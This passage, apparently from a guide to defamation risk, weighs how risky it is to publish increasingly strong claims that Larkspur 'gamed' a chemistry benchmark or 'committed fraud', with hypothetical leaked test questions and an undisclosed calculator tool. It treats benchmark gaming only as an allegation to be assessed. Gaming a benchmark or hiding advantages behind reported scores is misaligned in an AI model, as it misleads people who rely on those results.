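| "Larkspur gamed the chemistry benchmark." | Substantial risk. Many readers will understand a factual charge of deliberate cheating. | High risk. The group would probably have to prove that Larkspur acted deliberately. |
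| "Larkspur committed fraud." | High risk. The sentence alleges knowing deception, and the group has no evidence of it. | Very high risk. The group would have to prove dishonesty. |

The first sentence is safe only while the group believes it gives a fair picture. Once the group knew about Heron's calculator tool, publishing the old result without mentioning the tool would have been misleading. The statement's literal truth might not have protected the group, because courts consider what readers would take a statement to mean.

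The group might define "gamed" in the third sentence broadly enough to include carelessness. That definition would help in a technical paper whose readers see it before the accusation, but much less in a headline or social media post. Malwarebytes' published criteria did not get Enigma's case against it dismissed.

The fourth sentence would be risky even with good evidence of intent. Suppose the group obtained a genuine message in which a manager told staff to hide the leaked questions from customers. "Fraud" usually also means that someone relied on the deception and lost something by it, which the message wouldn't show. The group could instead quote the message, give its date and report what Larkspur told customers afterwards, so that readers could judge the company's conduct themselves.
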